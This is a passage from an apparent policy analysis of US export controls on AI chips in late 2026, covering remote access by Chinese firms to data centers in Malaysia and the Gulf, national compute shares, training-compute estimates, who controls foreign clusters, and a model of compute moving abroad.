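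Operators can't avoid the threshold by spreading customers across several buildings. The total includes "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and data over a network as a single system. Five linked sites that each rent 50 GB300s to Chinese companies would together exceed the threshold.

If a data center starts renting out more than the threshold after the chips arrive, its owner or operator needs a license at that point, even if the owner or operator had no part in the original purchase. The usual exemption for foreign-made products with only a small amount of controlled American content does not apply.

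The exemption for American companies in the five countries covers only the requirement based on location. Amazon can bring chips into Malaysia freely for its own cloud, but it needs a license to rent a large number of them to a Chinese AI developer.

#### Customer checks and the exemption for recommendations

Data centers, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must investigate their customers, including any direct or indirect Chinese ownership or control. This is a big change in Malaysia, where the law doesn't require data centers to disclose who uses their computing. A Singapore-registered cloud company could rent an entire data center in Johor and resell its computing time to a customer in Shanghai, so checking only the first tenant would miss the real user.

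BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as the software that online retailers and social media companies use to choose what to show each person. Some of the Chinese demand in Johor comes from such companies and could continue. The exemption will be hard to police, though, because a customer can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model. An operator would have to monitor what its customer was running, or at least how the chips were communicating.

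The rule also makes it harder for a Chinese company to have its own AI chips made through a foreign intermediary. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) required chip factories to presume that certain advanced chips were controlled AI chips unless they could show otherwise. The November rule gives designers in countries that need licenses fewer ways to overcome that presumption.

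#### Who gets 90 days

The 90-day transition applies to data centers that were already providing significant computing to Chinese or other D:5 companies when BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a license by about February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions". A separate 30-day provision covers some shipments already in transit.

Under the legal text, the restrictions apply to data centers anywhere that serve companies from arms-embargoed countries, which is why they matter so much in Johor. The press account *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes them as applying to data centers located in those countries. It also says the 90 days apply to companies with pending or ongoing chip sales. A Malaysian buyer waiting for its first shipment would be mistaken to rely on that, since the new country requirement took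 effect immediately.

Ninety days is a tight deadline because the operator has to obtain the license in that time, and the agencies' limit for reviewing an ordinary application is also 90 days. The penalty under the rule is possible restrictions on future exports, not an order to switch off the chips, so a data center with a profitable Chinese tenant and no plans to expand might decide to take the risk.

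Lawyers also disagree with BIS about how the law applied to earlier arrangements. The agency calls the remote-access control a "logical extension of existing controls", but Morrison Foerster describes several of the rule's claims about those arrangements as contestable. If a court accepted BIS's view, some landlords might already have broken the law under contracts they thought complied with the 2009 opinion.

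#### An unusual author

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally writes its own regulations, but *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), its announcement of the November rule, credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing and directing the rule. In *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations says, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS".

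The rule may be harder to predict because of who wrote it. Companies usually learn how BIS will interpret its regulations by asking the officials who drafted them. Under this rule, decisions about which countries to add or which services to license could depend more on the White House than on BIS's technical staff.

### Bills in Congress

The administration can change all these rules without a vote in Congress, as it did with the diffusion rule. Members of Congress have proposed laws that would be harder to reverse.

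The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS explicit authority to control access to chips over a network. The House passed it overwhelmingly in mid-January 2026, according to Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*, but it also needs the Senate's approval. BIS has now restricted remote access under its existing authority by regulating what data centers do with their chips. The act would still matter if a court found that BIS had exceeded that authority, or if a later administration wanted to control the cloud service itself.

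The November rule may have weakened the case for acting quickly. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, called the rule "an important step" in the committee's statement *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026).

The GAIN AI Act would make chipmakers offer scarce chips to American customers before selling them to countries of concern. Of the bills discussed here, it comes closest to legally guaranteeing that foreign sales won't slow the American buildout. The Senate put it in its version of the annual defense bill in 2025, but negotiators left it out of the final law that December. The Chip Security Act, which senators introduced in May 2025, would require a way to verify where exported chips are. This could make hosts like Malaysia easier to trust, because BIS would not have to rely on local inspections to find diverted chips.

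The AI OVERWATCH Act would let Congress review and block chip sales to China, much as it can for major arms sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in January 2026. If both chambers have not passed the bill when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it must be reintroduced.

### What each host can buy

The table shows the rules as of December 5, 2026 for chips as powerful as the H100 or GB300. In every host country, a company needs a license to receive these chips if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or a country under an arms embargo. The remote-access limit also applies in every host country.

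| Host | License needed? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | no for government agencies and eight named US companies; no for G42 and Core42 until April 6, 2027; yes for others | the final recipient and every end user must be approved |
| Saudi Arabia | yes | Humain has authorization for the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s, with security and reporting requirements |
| Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman | yes | BIS reviews each application |
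| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | no for US-headquartered companies; yes for others | exporters must report exempt shipments |
| Canada, Britain, Ireland, the Netherlands, Germany, Sweden, Finland | no | only the limits that apply everywhere |
| India | no | only the limits that apply everywhere, though BIS can add countries to the November list |
| China | yes | case-by-case review for the H200 class, with a volume cap, priority for US supply and customer checks; newer chips face a presumption of denial |

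## How much frontier computing is now abroad?

Most advanced AI chips still go to the United States, although many countries may buy them. In October 2026 Epoch AI used customs records to estimate that the United States had received 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 and China about 10% (*Geopolitics of AI*). Europe, Japan, the Gulf, Malaysia and everywhere else share the other 18%.

That 18% is small by American standards. Stanford HAI's annual survey, *AI Index Report 2026*, puts the world's AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. By that count, the countries outside the United States and China have about 3 million between them. Colossus 2, Elon Musk's data center in Memphis, Tennessee, has more than a third as much.

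### How researchers count chips by country

Factories in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, so Epoch AI can use customs records to track the chips from there. It then adds the chips that China makes for itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026) reports that China has about 18% of the world's AI chips by number. Its share of compute is lower because it relies on weaker chips, partly as a result of export controls.

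Customs records are least reliable where people smuggle chips. Juniewicz found in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The difference is enough to buy the IT hardware for a site of about 100 MW, so some of the compute that seems to be in Malaysia may be in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, is roughly a third of China's total compute.

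In May 2025, the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance on Epoch AI's list of individual clusters, and China had 15%. The list includes only the clusters that researchers find, and the Federal Reserve (2026), which used the same data, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the study behind the list, notes that the data also don't show who uses each cluster.

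Epoch AI estimates the power of the largest sites using satellite images, permits and company documents. It bases each estimate on the visible cooling equipment or, if it knows which chips are inside, on their number and type. About 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The database mostly covers sites that will reach at least 100 MW, with a lower threshold outside the United States. It could still miss much of Malaysia's capacity, because the country's 55 operating data centers average about 25 MW.

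Some published rankings are far off. TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025* lists the UAE at 23.1 million H100-equivalents and China at 400,000. The UAE figure is larger than Stanford HAI's total for the whole world, and the Chinese figure is smaller than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggled chips alone. The ranking presumably counts planned sites, including the 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi.

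### Has the American share fallen?

The United States has acquired a rising share of the world's new AI compute while opposition to data centers has grown. Its share was 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何, compared with an average of 72% since 2022.

That figure can't reflect the pauses in New York and Texas, which began in July and August 2026. Chips that arrived early that year went into buildings that developers had planned at least a year before, so the figure can show only the effects, if any, of the grid queues and county disputes of 2024 and 2025. A site that a state blocked in the summer of 2026 would probably have opened in the second half of 2027 or later, so customs records won't show the effect of the pauses before then.

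Developers weren't planning a large move abroad in 2025. North America had 80% of the power in that year's proposals for campuses above 100 MW, according to Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). A large move would have lowered the American share, but some compute may still have moved abroad, because that share might have risen further without the obstacles to building in the US.

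Other countries have to build quickly just to keep their share. Josh You calculates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. A host that adds the same amount of compute every year therefore loses share. Abu Dhabi plans to add 250 MW every quarter until 2031, so each addition would provide more compute than the last only because newer chips perform better.

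Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that countries outside the United States, China and Europe will have around 11% of the world's compute by the end of the decade, a larger share than it assigns to Europe. Those countries and Europe would together have at most a little over 20%, compared with 18% now, so the forecast does not imply a large shift away from the United States and China.

### The Gulf and Malaysia beside one American site

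Colossus 2 was the largest AI data center in the world in September 2026, with 946 MW of IT power. By November, a campus that Amazon runs for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, had passed it.

| Place | What the figure covers | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | one AI site | 824 MW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | one AI site | 946 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | one AI site | 1,037 MW |
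| Six Gulf states | all operating data centers | 1,056 MW |
| Malaysia | all operating data centers | about 1,400 MW |
| North America | average yearly growth forecast for 2026 and 2027 | about 10,400 MW |

It is uncertain whether New Carlisle or Colossus 2 ranks higher, because the gap between them is smaller than the error in Epoch AI's estimates. It is much more certain that the New Carlisle campus, in Indiana, has about as much power as all the operating data centers in the six Gulf states combined, and many of the Gulf's data centers run ordinary business software. At the pace Knight Frank forecasts, North America adds as much capacity in about three months as the Gulf and Malaysia have together.

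Most of the next giant sites are also in the United States, including the five with the largest planned capacity in Epoch AI's ranking. Those five should reach a combined 9.1 GW by 2028.

Comparing megawatts can also overstate the computing capacity of a host with older or weaker chips. Huawei's data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. Epoch AI puts that at 7% of the compute at Colossus 2 in Memphis, which implies that Colossus 2 has nearly 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 has about two and a half times as much compute per megawatt as the Horinger site.

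The first 200 MW of capacity in Abu Dhabi will have better chips than Horinger. The 100,000 GB300s there will have about as much computing power as 250,000 H100s, or a little over a fifth of Colossus 2's. A site of that size would have been the largest in the world in the spring of 2025.

### Canada, India, Brazil and Norway

Companies have announced projects of a gigawatt or more in several countries outside the Gulf and Malaysia, which get most of the attention. The capacity figures below come from Europe 2031.

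| Host | Announced in gigawatt-scale projects | Does a company from outside the US need a chip license? |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 5 GW | yes, unless it is an approved entity |
| India | 5 GW | generally no |
| South Korea | 4 GW | generally no |
| Canada | 3.6 GW | generally no |
| Saudi Arabia | 3.5 GW | yes |
| Brazil | 2.5 GW | yes, since November 2026 |

The table is based on announcements, which may be a poor guide to what is running. The UAE ties for first place, but nobody has reported a working chip on its 5 GW campus. Europe 2031 itself predicts that multi-gigawatt projects in these countries will carry more risk than those in the United States or Europe.

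Canada looks like the easiest foreign destination for an American developer that is blocked from building at home. Chips can be shipped there without an export license, and Canadian sites can be close enough to American users for any kind of inference. A Canadian campus that serves customers in New York would be strong evidence of relocation, more so than one in Abu Dhabi that serves the Gulf.

India is harder to classify because it has a very large domestic market. Data centers there would probably grow to serve Indian companies and consumers regardless of what happened to data centers in Virginia. But India's planned tax holiday for foreign companies suggests that the government wants to export computing too.

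São Paulo is about 7,700 km from New York, just within the limit that Qu and colleagues set for most inference, so Brazil could handle some requests from the American east coast.

Norway competes for different customers. Its cool climate and plentiful hydropower suit European companies that can't get power in Frankfurt or Amsterdam. Norway is not in the European Union, so computing that moved there from Germany would leave the EU but stay in Europe.

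### What the foreign clusters are for

No public record divides foreign compute into training, inference and research. Operators can also run several kinds of work in one building at once, or divide the building among customers. The best evidence of how the compute is used is about who rents the chips.

Many of the companies renting computing in Malaysia are Chinese. Megaspeed, the cloud company that Washington blacklisted in November, bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies, according to Grunewald (2026), *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. That would equip about 150 MW of data centers. Grunewald thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute. If smuggled chips are a third of the total, as in Epoch AI's median estimate, remote access accounts for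 perhaps 15%, or around 300,000 H100-equivalents. This rough figure suggests that Chinese companies use more advanced computing abroad than the first block in Abu Dhabi will contain.

Some data centers with American chips also run Chinese models for other customers. Bresnick (2026) argues in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models* that American chips and cloud services help those models spread. This work is inference (running trained models), which can take place in any country with a cloud provider.

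The large Gulf clusters haven't opened, so their uses are still plans.

### Has anyone trained a frontier model there?

Public databases can't show whether a developer has trained a frontier model in the Gulf or Southeast Asia. According to *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard*, the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated training compute in Epoch AI's database of notable models. But the database assigns each model to the countries associated with it, regardless of where the chips were. If Alibaba trained a model in Johor, the database would count it as Chinese.

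Southeast Asia is the more likely place to find frontier computing, because Chinese developers already rent advanced chips there. Alibaba could have used the chips it rented either to develop large models or to sell cloud services, since it does both.

American developers have practical reasons to train at home. A large run is simplest on a single site, and the biggest sites are American. Epoch AI's list of record-holders since August 2024 includes Google's site at Papillion, Musk's and Microsoft's large campuses, New Carlisle and Meta's Prometheus. The size of the largest site has doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a foreign campus that takes two years to build would need to be about ten times the size of today's largest site to hold the record when it opened.

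Domestic sites also avoid export licensing and the war in the Gulf, and the UAE's small cost advantage is little compensation for either.

### A month on 35,000 chips

However, a frontier model may not need a record-breaking site. On December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published data on the company's training in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ (a hundred trillion trillion) operations to train, including some that set performance records.

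The 35,000 GB300s that Washington authorized for Humain in 2025 could do that many operations in about a month. Each chip performs up to 2.5 quadrillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. (Export rules give the GB300 a higher score than this implies because they count its faster 4-bit mode.) Chips in a real training run spend much of their time waiting for data, so 40% of the maximum is a reasonable assumption:

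35,000 × 2.5 quadrillion × 0.4 = 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

Dividing 10²⁶ by that speed gives 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days. The cluster would need about 7% as much power as Colossus 2.

The same calculation works for other models and for the 100,000 chips due in Abu Dhabi. The estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 come from *Power & grid demand*, a website that reproduces Epoch AI's list of the largest training runs.

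| Training run | Operations | On 35,000 chips | On 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6 × 10²⁵ | 3 weeks | 1 week |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 33 days | 12 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5.5 months | 2 months |
| One guess for Anthropic's next large model | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 16 months | 6 months |

*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, says that the Claude limit covers the later stages of training as well as the first. The limit applies to most of the models, but the exceptions may be the strongest ones. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the post, thinks that Anthropic's largest models probably exceeded it. The last row of the table is also Nesov's guess, for a training run that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027.

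A modest foreign cluster could train a model at or near the 2026 frontier. The first block in Abu Dhabi could probably train the next generation too, if its operator devoted most of the site to training for several months.

The chips wouldn't be enough without Anthropic's methods. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude and that recent gains owe a lot to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors. A developer with weaker methods might need several times as many operations for the same result, so training would take several months instead of one.

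### Why developers still want millions of chips

Final training runs use only a small part of a frontier developer's compute. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. If they had an average of 2 million H100-equivalents that year, allowing for growth between January and December, those chips could have completed about 250 training runs of 10²⁶ operations each at 40% utilization. The three companies released far fewer than 250 frontier models, so most of the compute must have gone to other uses.

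Research takes some of it. To find an algorithm that makes training cheaper, researchers have to try many ideas, and each test needs chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes this with a simple model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The research labor can be human or AI. If a developer kept all its researchers but had only a tenth of the compute for their experiments, its progress would fall to about 35% of the earlier rate (0.1^0.45). The exponent is an assumption, but researchers clearly need chips to find out which of their ideas work. A company that moved only its final training run to Saudi Arabia would still need a lot of compute for the research that comes before it.

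Inference needs chips all year round. Epoch AI finds that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the supply of chips. The 35,000 GB300s equal about 88,000 H100s, less than 5% of the 2 million in the example. They could train a good model in a month but then serve only a small fraction of the customers who wanted it.

Developers that need more chips can often get them without going abroad. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that most AI compute probably goes to users other than frontier labs, and five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own 71% of the world's total. A developer that loses a planned site can try to outbid those companies' other customers for chips that are already running. Anthropic uses Colossus 1, a data center owned by a direct competitor, Musk's SpaceXAI.

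That option will become more limited if the leading developers keep growing faster than the chip supply. Epoch AI expects that they may use a much larger share of the world's compute within a few years. They would then have fewer other customers to outbid, so if a site at home were blocked, they would have more reason to build in Canada, Johor or Abu Dhabi.

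## Who controls a cluster that stands abroad?

A host government can shut down a foreign cluster within hours, but it can't replace the chips without American permission. The company that operates the cluster decides what it computes from day to day. At Stargate UAE, for example, G42 is building the cluster on Emirati land, Nvidia supplies the chips, and Oracle and OpenAI will operate it.

### Legal authority and practical ability

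A government can have a legal right that it has no means to enforce. The table covers a cluster like Stargate UAE with Oracle as the operator.

| Action | Who has the legal authority | Who could actually do it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect the building | UAE authorities; US officials with Emirati consent | UAE authorities, G42, Oracle |
| Cut the power | UAE government | the state utility, G42 |
| Seize the chips | UAE government, under its own law | UAE police or armed forces |
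| Stop spare parts and updates | US government | Nvidia and other suppliers |
| Remove a customer | US and UAE governments | Oracle |

BIS has an export control officer in the UAE who works with the local authorities, according to the Federal Register. But the agency laid off staff in 2025 and lost $20 million of its budget, according to the American Security Project, a Washington think tank. Oracle's headquarters is probably a better source of information, since US authorities can demand records there without asking the UAE.

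The UAE's strongest but bluntest power is to have the utility cut off the cluster's electricity. The computing would stop as soon as the backup fuel ran out, but G42 would lose its income from the site, and the UAE would probably receive no further advanced chips.

Seizing the cluster would give the UAE working chips but not necessarily the data on them, because Oracle could revoke the encryption keys from abroad if it acted in time. Emirati government agencies are approved entities under the July 2026 rule, so moving the chips to a ministry might not require a US license.

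Washington can stop support for the chips, but the effect would be slow. Wise reports that the May 2026 guidance on Chinese-owned companies let data centers keep using and servicing their chips only "until further notice", which suggests that BIS believes it could order them to stop. Installed chips would keep running after such an order, but the operator couldn't replace those that failed.

A cooperative operator can remove a customer in minutes. Oracle would almost certainly obey a US order to do so, because most of its business depends on staying within US law. If G42 operated the cluster itself, Washington would have to rely more on threatening to withhold future chips.

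A government may have legal authority over data stored abroad but be unable to read it. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, requires American technology companies to hand over customer information subpoenaed in a criminal investigation, even if they store it abroad, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025). G42 and Microsoft built a cloud for the Emirati government that encrypts everything on it. G42 representatives said that foreign governments could obtain this data but not read it, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, a think tank study based on a visit in late 2024.

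### Keeping model weights secret

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte and fits on a portable drive. Every site that runs the model needs a copy, so serving a frontier model from Abu Dhabi exposes its weights to copying there, even if the developer trained it in Texas.

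Protecting a model's weights means keeping out hackers, stopping employees from copying files and limiting what anyone with access to the building can reach. G42 told Semafor that it uses only Western hardware, encrypts its computing systems and keeps them physically separate from the cameras and cooling equipment, which attackers could otherwise get in through. It also said that it screens workers, visitors and customers, and bars Chinese nationals from working at its data centers.

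The CSIS researchers toured a 21 MW site that G42 had built for Microsoft and found security consistent with normal industry practice, which protects against criminals better than against a state such as China. They couldn't fully verify G42's claims. The UAE government paid travel costs for some of the delegation but had no say in the study. The study also cites RAND research finding that model weights need much stronger protection than AI companies or cloud providers achieve anywhere, including in the United States.

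American sites have a security problem too, but a foreign site adds the risk that the host government could enter the building or pressure local staff. A developer could limit the damage by running only its older models there.

G42 calls its security rules the Regulated Technology Environment. After a meeting in March 2026, the State Department described the system as operational, according to Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to ‘Deepen’ AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026). G42 has also said it intends to track the use of its chips cryptographically. These commitments draw on US cybersecurity standards, but they focus on controlling and recording access and do not show that the site could withstand an attack by a foreign state.

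The commitments also became less binding in July 2026. When Washington approved G42's first large chip purchase in 2025, BIS promised to monitor whether the company met the security conditions, as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*. New shipments no longer need a license, so those conditions don't apply to them. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026) warn in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* that this could make model weights harder to protect. G42 still has a strong reason to keep its safeguards, because its license-free access expires in April 2027.

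### Data embassies

A data embassy is a data center that stands in one country but is under the legal jurisdiction of another. Estonia and Luxembourg agreed on the first in 2017, according to Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies*.

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law, under which a data center could hold a foreign entity's data and services under foreign law (Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025)). The draft has three types of hub. In a Private Hub, the foreign state would be the sole operator, according to DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025). In an Extended Hub, Saudi courts would assist in some way, though it is unclear how.

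The law does not appear to be in force. In *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, Introl expected a final text in early 2026, but the draft was still under review that June, according to *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026), a blog post from Across Africa News. The law would take effect 60 days after official publication.

The UAE's version is more a sales offer than a law. In January 2026, G42 was pitching "digital embassies" to foreign governments, according to Semafor's *G42 pitches digital embassy plan to foreign governments* (2026). It had already promoted the idea for more than a year, and its framework treats jurisdiction as following the computing work across borders, according to Middle East AI News' *G42 introduces framework for cross-border sovereign AI*. India and the UAE agreed that month to explore digital embassies, but they still had to set up the rules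 (New Kerala's *India, UAE to Explore 'Digital Embassies' for Sovereign Data Security* (2026)).

Embassy status would protect a customer from the host country's courts but not from a power cut, and it would not necessarily protect the customer from US law. If an Indian ministry stored its data with Microsoft in Abu Dhabi, the CLOUD Act would still apply to Microsoft. The US government is also campaigning against foreign governments' efforts to shield their data from American law, as Al Bayan reported in December 2026.

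US export rules apply to the chips themselves, whichever country's law governs the data on them. Even so, some analysts expected the Saudi law to help the kingdom get controlled chips, according to Computer Weekly. An American data embassy could in theory give US inspectors a right to enter a Saudi site, though Introl saw no sign that the United States would become a preferred partner.

### Do the deals pull the Gulf away from China?

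The Trump administration argues that selling chips to the Gulf ties the region to American technology. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the UAE and G42 critical partners at Davos in January 2026, according to *U.S. AI Advisor Sacks Highlights UAE and G42 as Critical Partners*, a G42 press release published by AAP. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Trump’s Seismic, Irrevocable Middle East AI Shift* calls the policy a gamble that the benefits of competing directly with Chinese companies will outweigh the increased risk of losing technology to adversaries.

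The argument depends partly on how hard it is to switch providers. A government that runs its services on Microsoft's cloud can't easily move them to Huawei's. Microsoft executives told the CSIS researchers that Chinese companies would have taken the Emirati business if Microsoft hadn't. This is plausible because, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles, Chinese companies offered Gulf states AI platforms with few restrictions after the US tightened its controls in 2023.

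Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* points out that Chinese companies can't match American companies in the quality or volume of advanced chips they supply. A Gulf government can credibly threaten to buy Chinese cloud services or models, but not to fill a gigawatt campus with Chinese chips. Washington could therefore probably have demanded more in return for American chips. Lawfare suggested requiring Gulf governments to replace Chinese cloud providers and limit their investments in Chinese AI.

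G42 gave up its stakes in ByteDance and other Chinese technology companies, and one of its representatives told CSIS researchers that the company had scrapped $1.7 billion to $2 billion of Chinese hardware. Microsoft staff saw workers removing Huawei equipment, though much of it had already lost value.

Other Emirati and Saudi institutions have changed less. G42's Chinese investments went to another Abu Dhabi fund, Lunate, which Sheikh Tahnoun also oversees. After the 2025 deals, Lawfare reported that an Emirati government platform still used Tencent's cloud and that Huawei was helping the Saudi government build a data platform. Aramco's venture capital arm joined a $400 million funding round for the Chinese AI company Zhipu in 2024.

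Israel, the UAE and Qatar deepened their AI cooperation with Washington in November 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *Middle East allies sign US AI pact as Nvidia crisis clouds* (2026). That supports the administration's case, though signing a pact is much easier than giving up Chinese suppliers.

### Who has leverage over whom?

Critics worry that hosts will gain power over the United States. *Don't Offshore American AI to the Middle East* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025) compares relying on Gulf data centers to America's former dependence on the region's oil. The comparison is limited because oil is used up and has to be bought again, while a company that loses a data center can move some of its work to chips elsewhere. This would be difficult if chips were scarce and the lost site were large.

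The Gulf still has too little computing capacity to have much leverage of this kind. Even if the full 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi opened, losing it would remove only about as much capacity as North America is forecast to add in six months.

That could change if the original deal goes ahead in full. Lawfare describes a preliminary agreement for the UAE to import 500,000 advanced chips a year, with 20% for G42 and the rest for American companies. At the power draw of a GB300 cabinet, each year's chips would need about 970 MW, close to the 1,000 MW a year (250 MW a quarter) that the campus partners plan to add. American companies would have most of the chips, but all the chips would depend on Emirati power.

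For now, Washington has more leverage over G42, the UAE's leading AI company, than G42 has over Washington. G42 executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies to keep the company's access to chips, according to a Bloomberg report summarized in TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

Critics say Washington wasted this advantage. Days after the 2025 deals, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy's *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries Are Any Good* (2025) proposed judging the deals by whether Trump had used American leverage to reduce the risks. By August 2026 the two, writing with Leber, had concluded that the UAE received its new status without making new security commitments or visible concessions on China. They also expected Saudi Arabia and Israel to ask for the same terms. The same two Carnegie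 researchers wrote or co-wrote all three articles, so the articles count as one assessment.

The administration responds that the UAE earned its status by supporting the US war against Iran and being America's largest trading partner in the Middle East, according to Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026). Leber and colleagues had warned that ending the license requirement would remove the limits on Chinese remote access. The new BIS rule weakened that objection in November by restoring limits on large-scale use, but it did not restore the conditions on protecting weights.

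Some members of Congress suspect that private interests influenced the chip approvals. At a hearing in February 2026, Democrats pointed out that a company with ties to Sheikh Tahnoun had bought 49% of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, World Liberty Financial. Jacob Helberg, the undersecretary of state for economic affairs, rejected the implication and said the United States wants to export AI chips anyway. TNW notes that nobody has made a finding of improper conduct.

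Gulf governments could also use the chips against their own citizens. RUSI's *Silicon Sandstorms* warns of surveillance, repression and military use. The CSIS study cites a Wired report on DarkMatter, an Emirati company that spied on journalists and activists, and says G42 reportedly absorbed large parts of the company after a 2019 scandal. An American operator can refuse such work, at some risk to its business in the country. The danger is greater in clusters that the Emirati government runs itself. Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, can now import chips without a license.

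### Can a government tell what a cluster is doing?

Satellite images can show roughly how much power a data center uses, but a government needs records from inside to learn what the chips are doing. The cluster's location matters most when the government wants to check that those records are accurate.

The pattern of chip use can suggest what a cluster is being used for. A large training run keeps its chips busy for weeks, while the load from people asking questions rises and falls with the time of day. G42 told Semafor that its monitoring could detect changes in computing that suggest a customer is training a very large model. This evidence isn't conclusive, because AI agents also work overnight and a customer could split a training run across several sites.

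G42 has offered to share such information with Washington. Helberg told Congress in February 2026 that the company had agreed to build a "common operating picture" to show American officials that nobody was misusing its clusters, as Combs (2026) reported in *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work*. A month later the State Department said that G42 and its American partners were still exploring it. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, from the UAE Embassy, describes a system that already tracks every workload and checks users in real time. The State Department's account is safer to rely on because the embassy is promoting the partnership.

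Even with a finished system, the encryption that keeps Emirati data from American prosecutors could also hide what a customer is computing. Inspectors would then have to rely on the customer's identity, the number of chips and the pattern of use.

A cluster can face fewer reporting requirements in the United States than abroad. A data center in Texas needs no export license, so it avoids the reporting conditions that BIS attached to G42's first chips. A G42 executive complained to the CSIS researchers that complying with such conditions was driving customers to less strict competitors. But the US government can pass a law giving itself new powers to inspect a Texas site, and enforce it with its own courts and police. In Abu Dhabi it would need the UAE's agreement, even if American investors owned G42.

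## What does relocation do to attempts to slow frontier AI?

An American limit on data center construction slows frontier AI only if the chips meant for the blocked sites sit unused or never get made. If hosts abroad can buy and power those chips, most of the blocked computing capacity gets built in other countries within a few years. A limit on the developer, wherever its servers are, doesn't have this weakness, though it has others.

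### A simple model of leakage

To rebuild abroad what it lost at home, a company needs chips, a foreign site with power and legal permission to ship. Whichever is scarcest sets the limit:

extra compute abroad = the smallest of (chips displaced from home, spare power abroad, exports allowed)

Dividing the result by the compute lost at home gives the leakage rate.

Suppose factories make enough AI chips each year to fill 15 GW of data centers. Without a restriction, American sites would install 10 GW of them and foreign sites 5 GW, roughly the split in Knight Frank's forecasts for all data centers. A restriction then cuts American installations by 4 GW a year, to 6 GW, for four years.

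#### Free exports and enough foreign power

If chip exports are unrestricted, foreign hosts can take every displaced chip once they have built data centers to house them. We assume they install no extra capacity in year 1, an extra 2 GW in year 2, and an extra 7 GW in each of years 3 and 4.

| End of year | Lost at home so far | Extra abroad so far | Chips in storage | Leakage | World is behind by |
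|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 GW | 0 GW | 4 GW | 0% | 3 months |
| 2 | 8 GW | 2 GW | 6 GW | 25% | 5 months |
| 3 | 12 GW | 9 GW | 3 GW | 75% | 2 months |
| 4 | 16 GW | 16 GW | 0 GW | 100% | nothing |

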